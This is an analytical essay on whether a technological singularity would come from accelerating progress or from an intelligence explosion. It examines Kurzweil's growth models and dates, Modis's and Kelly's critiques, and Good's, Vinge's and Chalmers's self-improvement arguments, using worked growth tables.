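# Is a technological singularity driven by the pace of progress or by intelligence improving itself?

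## What is being asked: levels, rates and feedback

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event, or short period, in which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to what follows. Writers disagree about what would cause it. Some argue that technological progress has been speeding up for a very long time and will eventually transform everything if it stays on the same curve. Others argue that progress will change in character once technology can be used to improve the intelligence that produces technology, however fast or slow it was before. Both ideas are often called "the singularity", sometimes in the same paragraph.

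### Levels, rates and shapes of growth

The *level of technology*, written A, is how capable technology is at a given moment. The *rate of progress*, written dA/dt, is how fast the level rises. The *growth rate* is the rate of progress divided by the level. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double.

"Accelerating" can mean that the absolute rate of progress is rising or that the percentage growth rate is rising. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3 in absolute terms and a step from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Something that doubles every two years is therefore accelerating in absolute terms, because each doubling adds more than the last, but its growth rate is constant.

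The table shows three imaginary technologies. Each starts at level 1 and at first gains 0.1 a year. They differ only in how the rate of progress depends on the level.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | constant: dA/dt = 0.1 | in proportion to the level: dA/dt = 0.1A | in proportion to the level squared: dA/dt = 0.1A² |
| Level at year 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
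| Level at year 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Level at year 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Level at year 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Growth rate at year 0 | 10% a year | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Growth rate at year 9 | 5% a year | 10% a year | 100% a year |
| Length of the first three doublings | 10, 20 and 40 years | 6.9 years each | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … comes to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years and the level has no finite value at year 10. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called *singular growth*. In a middle case, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the level climbs faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Any growth whose growth rate keeps rising is *super-exponential*, whether or not it is singular.

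In the row for year 2, the three levels lie within about 4% of one another, so anyone measuring with ordinary error would struggle to tell which rule was at work. The gap later becomes enormous. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

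Hardly anyone expects the infinity to be real. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treats it as a sign that the model no longer applies, much as singularities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories. In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fit well until about 1970, when population growth began to fall away from it.

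Units are a further difficulty. Transistors can be counted, but neither "technology" nor "intelligence" has a natural scale, and changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential. Thorstad raises this point about a claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. He asks what notion of intelligence would make the claim true and still let it support the argument. The same doubt applies to any claim about the shape of the curve made without specifying what is measured.

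### How one word came to mean several things

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The word entered this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and early theorist of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam reports this without quotation marks, though he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before, so the metaphor may be Ulam's own. The conversation he recalls is about the pace of progress and doesn't mention thinking machines.

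In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The pace of progress plays no part in this passage, which later writers took up.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas at a NASA symposium in March 1993, where he quoted both Ulam and Good. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that acceleration had been the "central feature" of the century, but that the "precise cause" of the coming change was the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He thought that von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which alone would bring only a glut of riches. But he based his date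 on the trend in computer hardware, which had improved so steadily that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. A hurried reader could therefore easily mistake the trend for the cause.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to attach the word "singularity" to the trend of accelerating progress, through a 2001 essay on what he called the law of accelerating returns and a 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, gives his date for the singularity as 2045. Kurzweil does not define the event by speed alone. As quoted in *Technological singularity*, an archived reference article, he wrote that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity", because they do not yet greatly expand our intelligence. He therefore disagrees with Vinge and Good less than the labels suggest. They differ over how the world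 reaches the singularity and whether the trend continues undisturbed afterwards.

Other writers left speed out of the definition. The Singularity Institute, a research group in California, defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a web page that gives this definition, lists several technologies, from artificial intelligence to genetic engineering, that could each create such intelligence once they reach "a threshold level of sophistication".

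Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" in his survey of the field. They include a phase transition to a new form of social organisation, a crisis brought on by rising complexity, and the inflexion point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. He also complained that some critics dismissed the subject because they thought it required a literal infinity.

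### Yudkowsky's three schools

The most useful classification is still that of Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. He listed himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, so he was not neutral. Sandberg traces an earlier version of this classification to Bostrom in 1998.

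He called Kurzweil's school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because it makes further change easier, so people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that can be used to predict fairly precisely when particular technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

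He calls Vinge's school *event horizon*. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on them, making the future different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The school argues that you must play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so you would need to be superhumanly intelligent to know what a superhuman intelligence will do.

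The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that makes better minds creates a feedback loop, in which the better minds can make still better ones. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a nuclear chain reaction. The process in this version produces minds far beyond human level before it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky adds that the path need not be a smooth exponential.

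Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another. If change speeds up, technology that improves minds arrives sooner than intuition suggests. Better minds could then improve that technology further, and a world run by them would be strange to us. The strong versions of the claims, however, contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that no such description is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old curve allows. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell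 this out. If the future beyond superhuman minds is wholly unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will contain a rapid climb to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky later gave up on the word "Singularity". When the science journalist John Horgan asked him how he differed from Kurzweil, he called it a "suitcase word" packed with incompatible meanings (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

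The event horizon is a thesis about what people can know, so one can hold it alongside either of the other two accounts, which concern what drives the change. Sandberg defines it as the future becoming impossible to predict because of rapid change *or* because of superhuman intelligence. Summarizing his position for an online discussion in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) kept two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Vinge belongs with Good on the question of the driver, because he treats the loss of understandability as a consequence of superhuman intelligence.

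### The question itself

Machine intelligence can surpass ours without progress accelerating, and the reverse is also possible. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate until it passes the human level. Nothing has accelerated, though the change may look sudden because people notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences a long way below it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) warns against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general economic speedup. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of a world where computers run emulations of scanned human brains. The economy in that model doubles in a matter of months, yet no mind in it is smarter than the smartest existing human. Defining the singularity by pace would include Hanson's world and exclude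 the linear takeover, while defining it by minds surpassing ours would do the reverse.

Both sides of the dispute involve feedback. Kurzweil's law, as Sandberg summarises it, begins from positive feedback, in which the methods from one stage of development help to build the next. The exponential column of the table also has feedback, since its rate of progress depends on its level. So the dispute has to be about something more specific than whether there is feedback.

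Accounts of the feedback loop differ partly in what they include in it. Kurzweil includes technology in general, along with the money and effort that successful technologies attract. Good includes the designer, a mind that produces a better mind. Growth economists have a version that includes the number of people doing research, so that more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. Recent writers on AI divide the loop further. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and expects AI to automate the software loop first and the chip production loop last.

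The two sides also disagree about whether the feedback loop is already closed. In Kurzweil's account, it has been running since the first tools, and even since biological evolution began, because he counts both as part of the same process. On the intelligence account, it has never run in full. Yudkowsky argues that agriculture, science and computers all brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to make brains bigger or neurons faster. Human brains were much the same when people designed the microchip as when they first planted wheat. Vinge, however, counted every improvement in people's access to information as in some sense a gain over natural intelligence, and thought that a scientist with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he is right, the loop can close gradually as machines do a growing share of the design work, with no single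 date on which it closes.

That disagreement matters for forecasting. If the loop closed long ago, the historical record already includes its effects, so it is at least reasonable to try extending the record. If the loop has yet to close, every past data point comes from a world run by the same human brain, and the record cannot show what happens when that changes. Yudkowsky told Horgan that smarter-than-human AI "breaks your graphs". Sandberg, from a less committed position, similarly holds that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. This makes the intelligence account hard to refute with past growth data, but it also makes timing hard to predict. Yudkowsky conceded in the same interview that he had no graph of progress towards the point where AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, so he could not say whether it was near or far.

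## Accelerating change: the case that the pace itself leads to a singularity

Kurzweil uses many graphs to put dates on the singularity. They rest on a claim about evolution, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies to both living things and machines. The claim is that each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next, so the next stage comes sooner. DNA kept a record of what had worked, and later forms of life could build on it. Kurzweil argues that technology continues the same process by faster means. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), they designed new ones on workstations that worked out many of the details automatically.

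As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it. Kurzweil treats this spending as a second feedback loop, which adds to the growth from the first.

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, then replaced them. Kurzweil thinks this is typical because research money goes to possible successors while the old method is levelling off. He attributes lasting exponential growth across technologies to the succession of these S-curves. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow it.

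The usual objection is that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity in changing markets, both of which he calls "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but says they will not constrain it for a century or two.

### The computing data and the chart of events

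Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

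Four years later he published a formula for the trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In it, calculations per second for $1,000 equal 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11), where x is the number of centuries since 1900. The values below come from this formula, and those after 2000 are extrapolations.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
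|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The other main piece of evidence is a chart of the shrinking gaps between major events. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, Cambrian body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, the printing press about a century to spread, and the World Wide Web a few years. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade; with continuous doubling, the total is closer to 15,000. Both numbers depend on what counts as a year of progress, and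 the chart can be used to define that unit only if it includes the right events.

### The model in the appendix

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* turns the argument into equations with three variables. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil starts from two assumptions:

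- V = c₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂V, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The rate of progress is proportional to the level W, so W grows as an ordinary exponential, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), with a constant doubling time.

The model therefore already contains feedback, since more knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Kurzweil made the same point in 2001, when he described an earlier version as covering technology's power to "foster its own next generation". The feedback involves computing power of any kind, including that of census machines. The equations leave out engineers, although people designed every machine on the chart.

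To get the upward bend, he adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to the number of machines as well as their power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W gives a growth rate of c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. If spending doubles every ten years, the growth rate does too, so a doubling time of about four years shrinks to about two a decade later. The solution, W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), is an exponential inside an exponential, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. W grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date.

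Kurzweil describes the spending as a feedback loop in which better computers attract more money. In his equations, however, spending (N) depends only on time and would keep rising even if knowledge (W) stopped growing. If spending instead rose in proportion to knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge would grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil also thinks that V = c₁W, which makes computing power proportional to knowledge, is too cautious. A better circuit and a faster algorithm each multiply a computer's speed, so their effects compound. "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive", he wrote in 2004. In the appendix, he supposes that each equal step in knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so that dW/dt = C^W for some C greater than 1. Knowledge then grows slowly at first and reaches infinity at t = 1/ln C. He adds that even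 dW/dt = W² produces an infinity, as does any other power of W above 1.

In Kurzweil's own model, the assumption he considers more realistic leads to a literal singularity, but he rejects that result. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he says that the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason rules out only the end point, because growth could follow a hyperbola for a long way before reaching a physical limit. The second reason is better, but the two kinds of curve are so similar in their early stages that a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other.

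Kurzweil replaces C^W with another formula, dW/dt = W + W ln W. The logarithm comes from his guess that when the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, so a network of n users is worth about n log n in total. The solution he prints, W = exp(eᵗ), is for dW/dt = W ln W, but the full equation also gives a double exponential. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued networks at n², which Kurzweil thinks is too high. With Metcalfe's figure, the model would return to W² and reach infinity in finite time. I would not put much weight on this distinction, because it rests on the value of a network to its users and nothing in the computing data tests it directly.

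### Modis: the choice of events and the levelling of S-curves

Kurzweil took the data for a central chart of events from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his most persistent critics. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had gathered lists of evolutionary turning points from various scientific sources. The 302 entries fell into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the Internet. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, openly acknowledges faults in the data. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

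He also wonders, as devil's advocate, whether there has been any acceleration at all. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and that alone could make the milestones cluster near the present. Someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, but he doubts that anyone will think so in a thousand years. The objection is hard to answer for any list of "important" events, but it does not apply to the computing data, which are based on speeds and prices.

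Modis nevertheless used the list to make a forecast. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, so halving the gap between milestones doubles the change. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. The exponential put the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The other was a bell-shaped curve, which describes the rate of growth along an S-curve. It peaked in the mid-1990s and put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* treats the data as consistent with either the first half of an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity.

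Neither forecast has done well. Modis (2022) revisited the question after twenty years, found that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared, and stood by the S-curve's dates of 2033 and 2078. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone already reached, as important as the Internet, and expects the next in about 2050 to 2052. AI therefore arrived at least eight years before the S-curve's date of 2033. In his 2012 list, the Internet comes 45 years after the cluster that includes the transistor and nuclear energy. If AI arrived by 2025, the gap between the Internet and AI was thirty years at most, and by his definition a shorter gap means more change. Modis (2026) still fits the milestones to a bell-shaped curve and suggests that complexity may be at its peak now, some thirty years after the peak in his earlier fit.

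Modis's argument about S-curves does not depend on the milestones. The logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, describes a process whose growth is proportional both to its current size and to the amount left below its ceiling. Far from the ceiling, it looks exponential. Modis calculates that the logistic and exponential curves differ by 15%, enough for most people to notice, once the process reaches 13% of its ceiling. He also holds that a process below roughly a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society. From these two thresholds, and from examples such as US oil production, he concludes that a trend that already matters but still looks exponential can grow only by a further factor of about seven to fourteen.

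That rule is hard to believe for computing. Computers mattered to society by 1980, and on Kurzweil's formula their speed per dollar rose more than 20,000-fold over the next twenty years. Modis argues more convincingly that the small S-curves of successive technologies can together form a larger one, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves ended, so a series of successful replacements does not guarantee another.

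Kurzweil's reply appeared with Modis's chapter. He pointed out that he had described S-curves at length himself, and complained that Modis had measured the wrong things. The number of Internet users must level off because there are only so many people, and transistors per chip belong to one technology. Calculations per second per constant dollar can be compared across technologies, and Kurzweil saw no slowdown in that measure in well over a century. He considered Modis's charts of economic output, population, road deaths and AIDS cases irrelevant because these are not information technologies.

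Kurzweil is right about the measures, but his defence narrows his law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he said that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". If the law covers only information technology, a smooth curve for computing does not by itself show that the rest of life will speed up at the same pace.

He says only that the point about the larger S-curve is irrelevant and does not contradict his conclusions. Yet he accepts that physics limits computation, with room for a further improvement of trillions of times. He and Modis therefore both accept a ceiling but disagree about its height, which cannot be determined from data on the early part of an S-curve. Modis's own figures for world population show how uncertain such estimates are. His fit to the years since 1900 levels off within this century, while his fit to the past two thousand years has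 a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%.

### Kelly: no date on an exponential is special

The writer Kevin Kelly accepts that the growth is exponential but denies that it leads to an event. In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, written about 2006 and reposted twenty years later, he argues that an exponential curve has the same shape wherever one looks. A quantity that doubles every year has always gained half its present size in the past twelve months. On a graph with an ordinary scale, the most recent growth looks almost vertical. When the graph is extended by ten years, that stretch looks flat and the newest growth looks almost vertical instead. Kelly therefore calls the singularity "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively".

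Kelly makes the same complaint about the chart of events, which stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it put the singularity "now". Kelly suggests that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". The chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it cannot be extended to a future date. He says the chart is meant only to show that acceleration has happened. An exponential can be extended on a chart with ordinary calendar years on its horizontal axis, he says, but only after checking that new technologies are available to sustain it. This is a sensible rule, and it means the chart of events cannot be used to date the singularity.

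He concedes the main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere and the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argues that the consequences differ from one level to another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world.

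Kelly's objection is strictly correct only for a plain exponential. On a double exponential the doubling time shrinks, and a hyperbola has a special date, when it goes to infinity. Kurzweil could have pointed to the shrinking doubling time, but he appealed instead to the level that technology has reached, which is the kind of argument the other side makes. Kelly later moved in the same direction. Replying to a reader who argued that the question had never been about rate, he admitted that he had conflated exponential growth with a change of phase, and said that a change of phase could come "any day now".

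### What fixes the dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book, as quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, defines the singularity by pace, as a period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil derives the dates separately, by picking an amount of computing he considers significant and using the curve to find the year in which it becomes affordable.

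*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* estimates the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By its formula, $1,000 buys that much in about 2023, and one cent buys it in about 2037. The capacity of ten billion brains, 10²⁶, costs $1,000 in about 2049. These dates are not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's capacity. The paper gives 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, as the capacity that might be needed to simulate every detail of the neurons, and by the same formula this delays the dates by only about nine years.

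Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and Kurzweil accepts this. In his reply to Kelly, he expected researchers to work out "within about twenty years" how the several hundred regions of the brain operate, and to use the results as software. He gives 2029 as the date when a machine will pass a valid Turing test by holding a conversation as a human would. That date depends on a forecast about brain science as well as on the price of computing.

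The later date, 2045, depends on a larger threshold. Kurzweil sets the singularity in that year because he expects the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The billion appears to come from figures in the appendix. The world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains, a year's spending buys a billion times that capacity. The formula gives about 2049 for this, roughly four years later than Kurzweil's date, so the reconstruction is close but not exact.

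AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds no explanation for Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. The number might be an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. But Kurzweil also predicts striking events for the early 2030s, and AI Impacts cannot see why those would not transform human life if the events of the 2040s would. Vinge, in a comment printed with Modis's chapter, also took the critical question to be what level of computation and software is sufficient. A curve can be used to estimate when a chosen threshold will be reached, but not to choose the threshold.

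Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stands by the first, and a Hungarian news story of 24 September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reports that he still holds to his forecasts. But his description of what will happen in 2045 has changed. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he speaks of people multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says "many millions-fold", according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. These phrases may not measure exactly the same thing. Still, by his formula, a threshold a thousand times lower should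 be reached about seven years sooner, and he has not moved the date.

Kurzweil does expect something new at high levels of machine intelligence. He says that such machines will have access to their own design and will improve it in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people can no longer follow, which "will mark the Singularity". This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, and it concerns what technology can do once it reaches a certain level. But the formula behind his dates has no term for this self-improvement. He fitted it to twentieth-century machines, and it extends their gradual acceleration smoothly through 2029 and on to 2049, with no break when machines begin to redesign themselves. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, he likewise expects a "soft takeoff", a gradual passage from human-level AI to something far more capable,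 and so described himself as somewhat conservative among believers in the singularity.

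## Intelligence feedback: the case that the level of technology is what matters

Writers in Good's tradition, by contrast, think the decisive change comes when technology is good enough to improve intelligence, either by producing artificial minds or by enhancing human ones. They consider this decisive because the improved minds are then better at making the next improvement. The pace of progress before that point matters much less to these writers.

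Good (1959) presented the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture for IBM, six years before his well-known paper. He argued that once someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", it could design an even better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". "Good enough" is a condition on what the machine can do, and it specifies no date or rate of progress.

By 1965 Good had raised the standard to an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. His argument requires less, because a machine that designed machines better than its own designers did could in principle start the same process even if it were mediocre at everything else. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute the argument, which never depended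 on the date. Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuits. He declined to guess at the principles of later ones, because machines would design them.

Vinge also put greater-than-human intelligence first and treated faster progress as mostly a result. He wrote that once greater intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and may well include the creation of still more intelligent beings in still less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can try out variations on living bodies. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this analogy, the speed came from a new ability and did not require natural selection to speed up first.

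His account of how the singularity might fail to happen shows the order of causes more clearly. If brains turned out to be far more powerful computers than most researchers believed, Vinge wrote, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines and a golden age, but progress would end. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) described a software version of this failure, in which programs improve only logarithmically with hardware and so remain too weak to support radical hardware research. Kurzweil expects the hardware trend to lead to machine intelligence, whereas in Vinge's scenario the trend ends unless machines become capable enough to sustain it.

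The Singularity Institute's overview, *What is the Singularity?*, separates level from speed even more sharply. It treats the arrival of smarter-than-human minds as more important than faster thinking or repeated self-improvement. On this definition, a single mind well beyond the human range would count as a singularity even if it never built another. As part of its evidence, the institute notes that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and estimates the genetic difference at no more than twelve million bytes. This suggests that a modest difference in design can matter enormously. The comparison is less informative about how hard such a difference is to find, since evolution took about five million years to produce this one.

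The level of technology could therefore matter because smarter minds would do things that people cannot, and because they would build still smarter minds. Only the second reason involves feedback, and it needs more argument.

### An explosion with no acceleration before it

A small example shows whether the argument requires progress to accelerate. Suppose that the level of technology, A, rises at a constant rate of 1 a year from 50 to 100, and that at 100 technology can begin to improve the intelligence that produces it. From then on, the rate of progress depends on the level, with dA/dt = A²/10,000.

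| Years after the threshold | Level if the old pace continued | Level under the new rule | Rate of progress under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 110 | 111 | 1.2 a year |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 a year |
| 75 | 175 | 400 | 16 a year |
| 87.5 | 187.5 | 800 | 64 a year |
| 100 | 200 | no finite value | no finite value |

Growth does not accelerate before the threshold. In percentage terms it slows, from 2% a year at level 50 to 1% a year at level 100, so a forecaster who studied only those fifty years would have had no reason to expect an explosion. The rate doesn't jump at the threshold either, because the new rule gives exactly 1 a year at level 100. Ten years later the level is only about 1% above the old line. It then doubles in ever shorter times, with an asymptote at year 100.

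The explosion in the table comes entirely from the rule assumed for growth after the threshold. A different rule, dA/dt = A/100, also starts at 1 a year, but the level then doubles only every 69 years and never becomes infinite. If each step beyond the threshold were hard enough, progress could slow down instead. The example shows only that an explosion does not require acceleration beforehand. Such acceleration also does not guarantee an explosion, because a technology could double every year and still stop permanently at level 90.

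The earlier pace does determine when the level reaches the threshold. At 2 a year instead of 1, it would take 25 years instead of 50.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take this position in *Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. They say they do not assume that Moore's law will continue or that progress in AI will accelerate. Yudkowsky, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, called Moore's law "a red herring" and doubted that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just better hardware.

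Modis's S-curves are a serious problem for Kurzweil's dates, because a trend that levels off cannot reach its thresholds on schedule. But they are a problem for the intelligence argument only if progress levels off before the threshold. Critics of that argument would do better to challenge the rule that applies once the threshold is reached.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into parts so that opponents could say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gives three premises:

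1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

David Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level. His timetable is deliberately loose. He expects human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step "soon after" the one before, meaning within decades. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. He also thought hardware trends were a poor guide, because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

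For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires people to build the first AI with what he calls an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level minds, but improving the process does not produce more intelligent ones. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, however, and he expects at least one method of that kind to work.

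The third premise contains the feedback. The first machine that is more intelligent than any human is better at design than its creators were, so it should be able to build a machine that surpasses it by about as much as it surpasses them. That machine can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

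Chalmers regards this as the most promising place to attack the argument. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or may have little to do with skill at design. Returns may also diminish. If a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the whole series ends only about 21% above where it began. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the limit, and that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The Turing example gives the thesis some support, but not much, because it compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis concerns a series of designers who each start where the last one finished.

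This argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that roughly match ordinary judgements about who or what is more intelligent.

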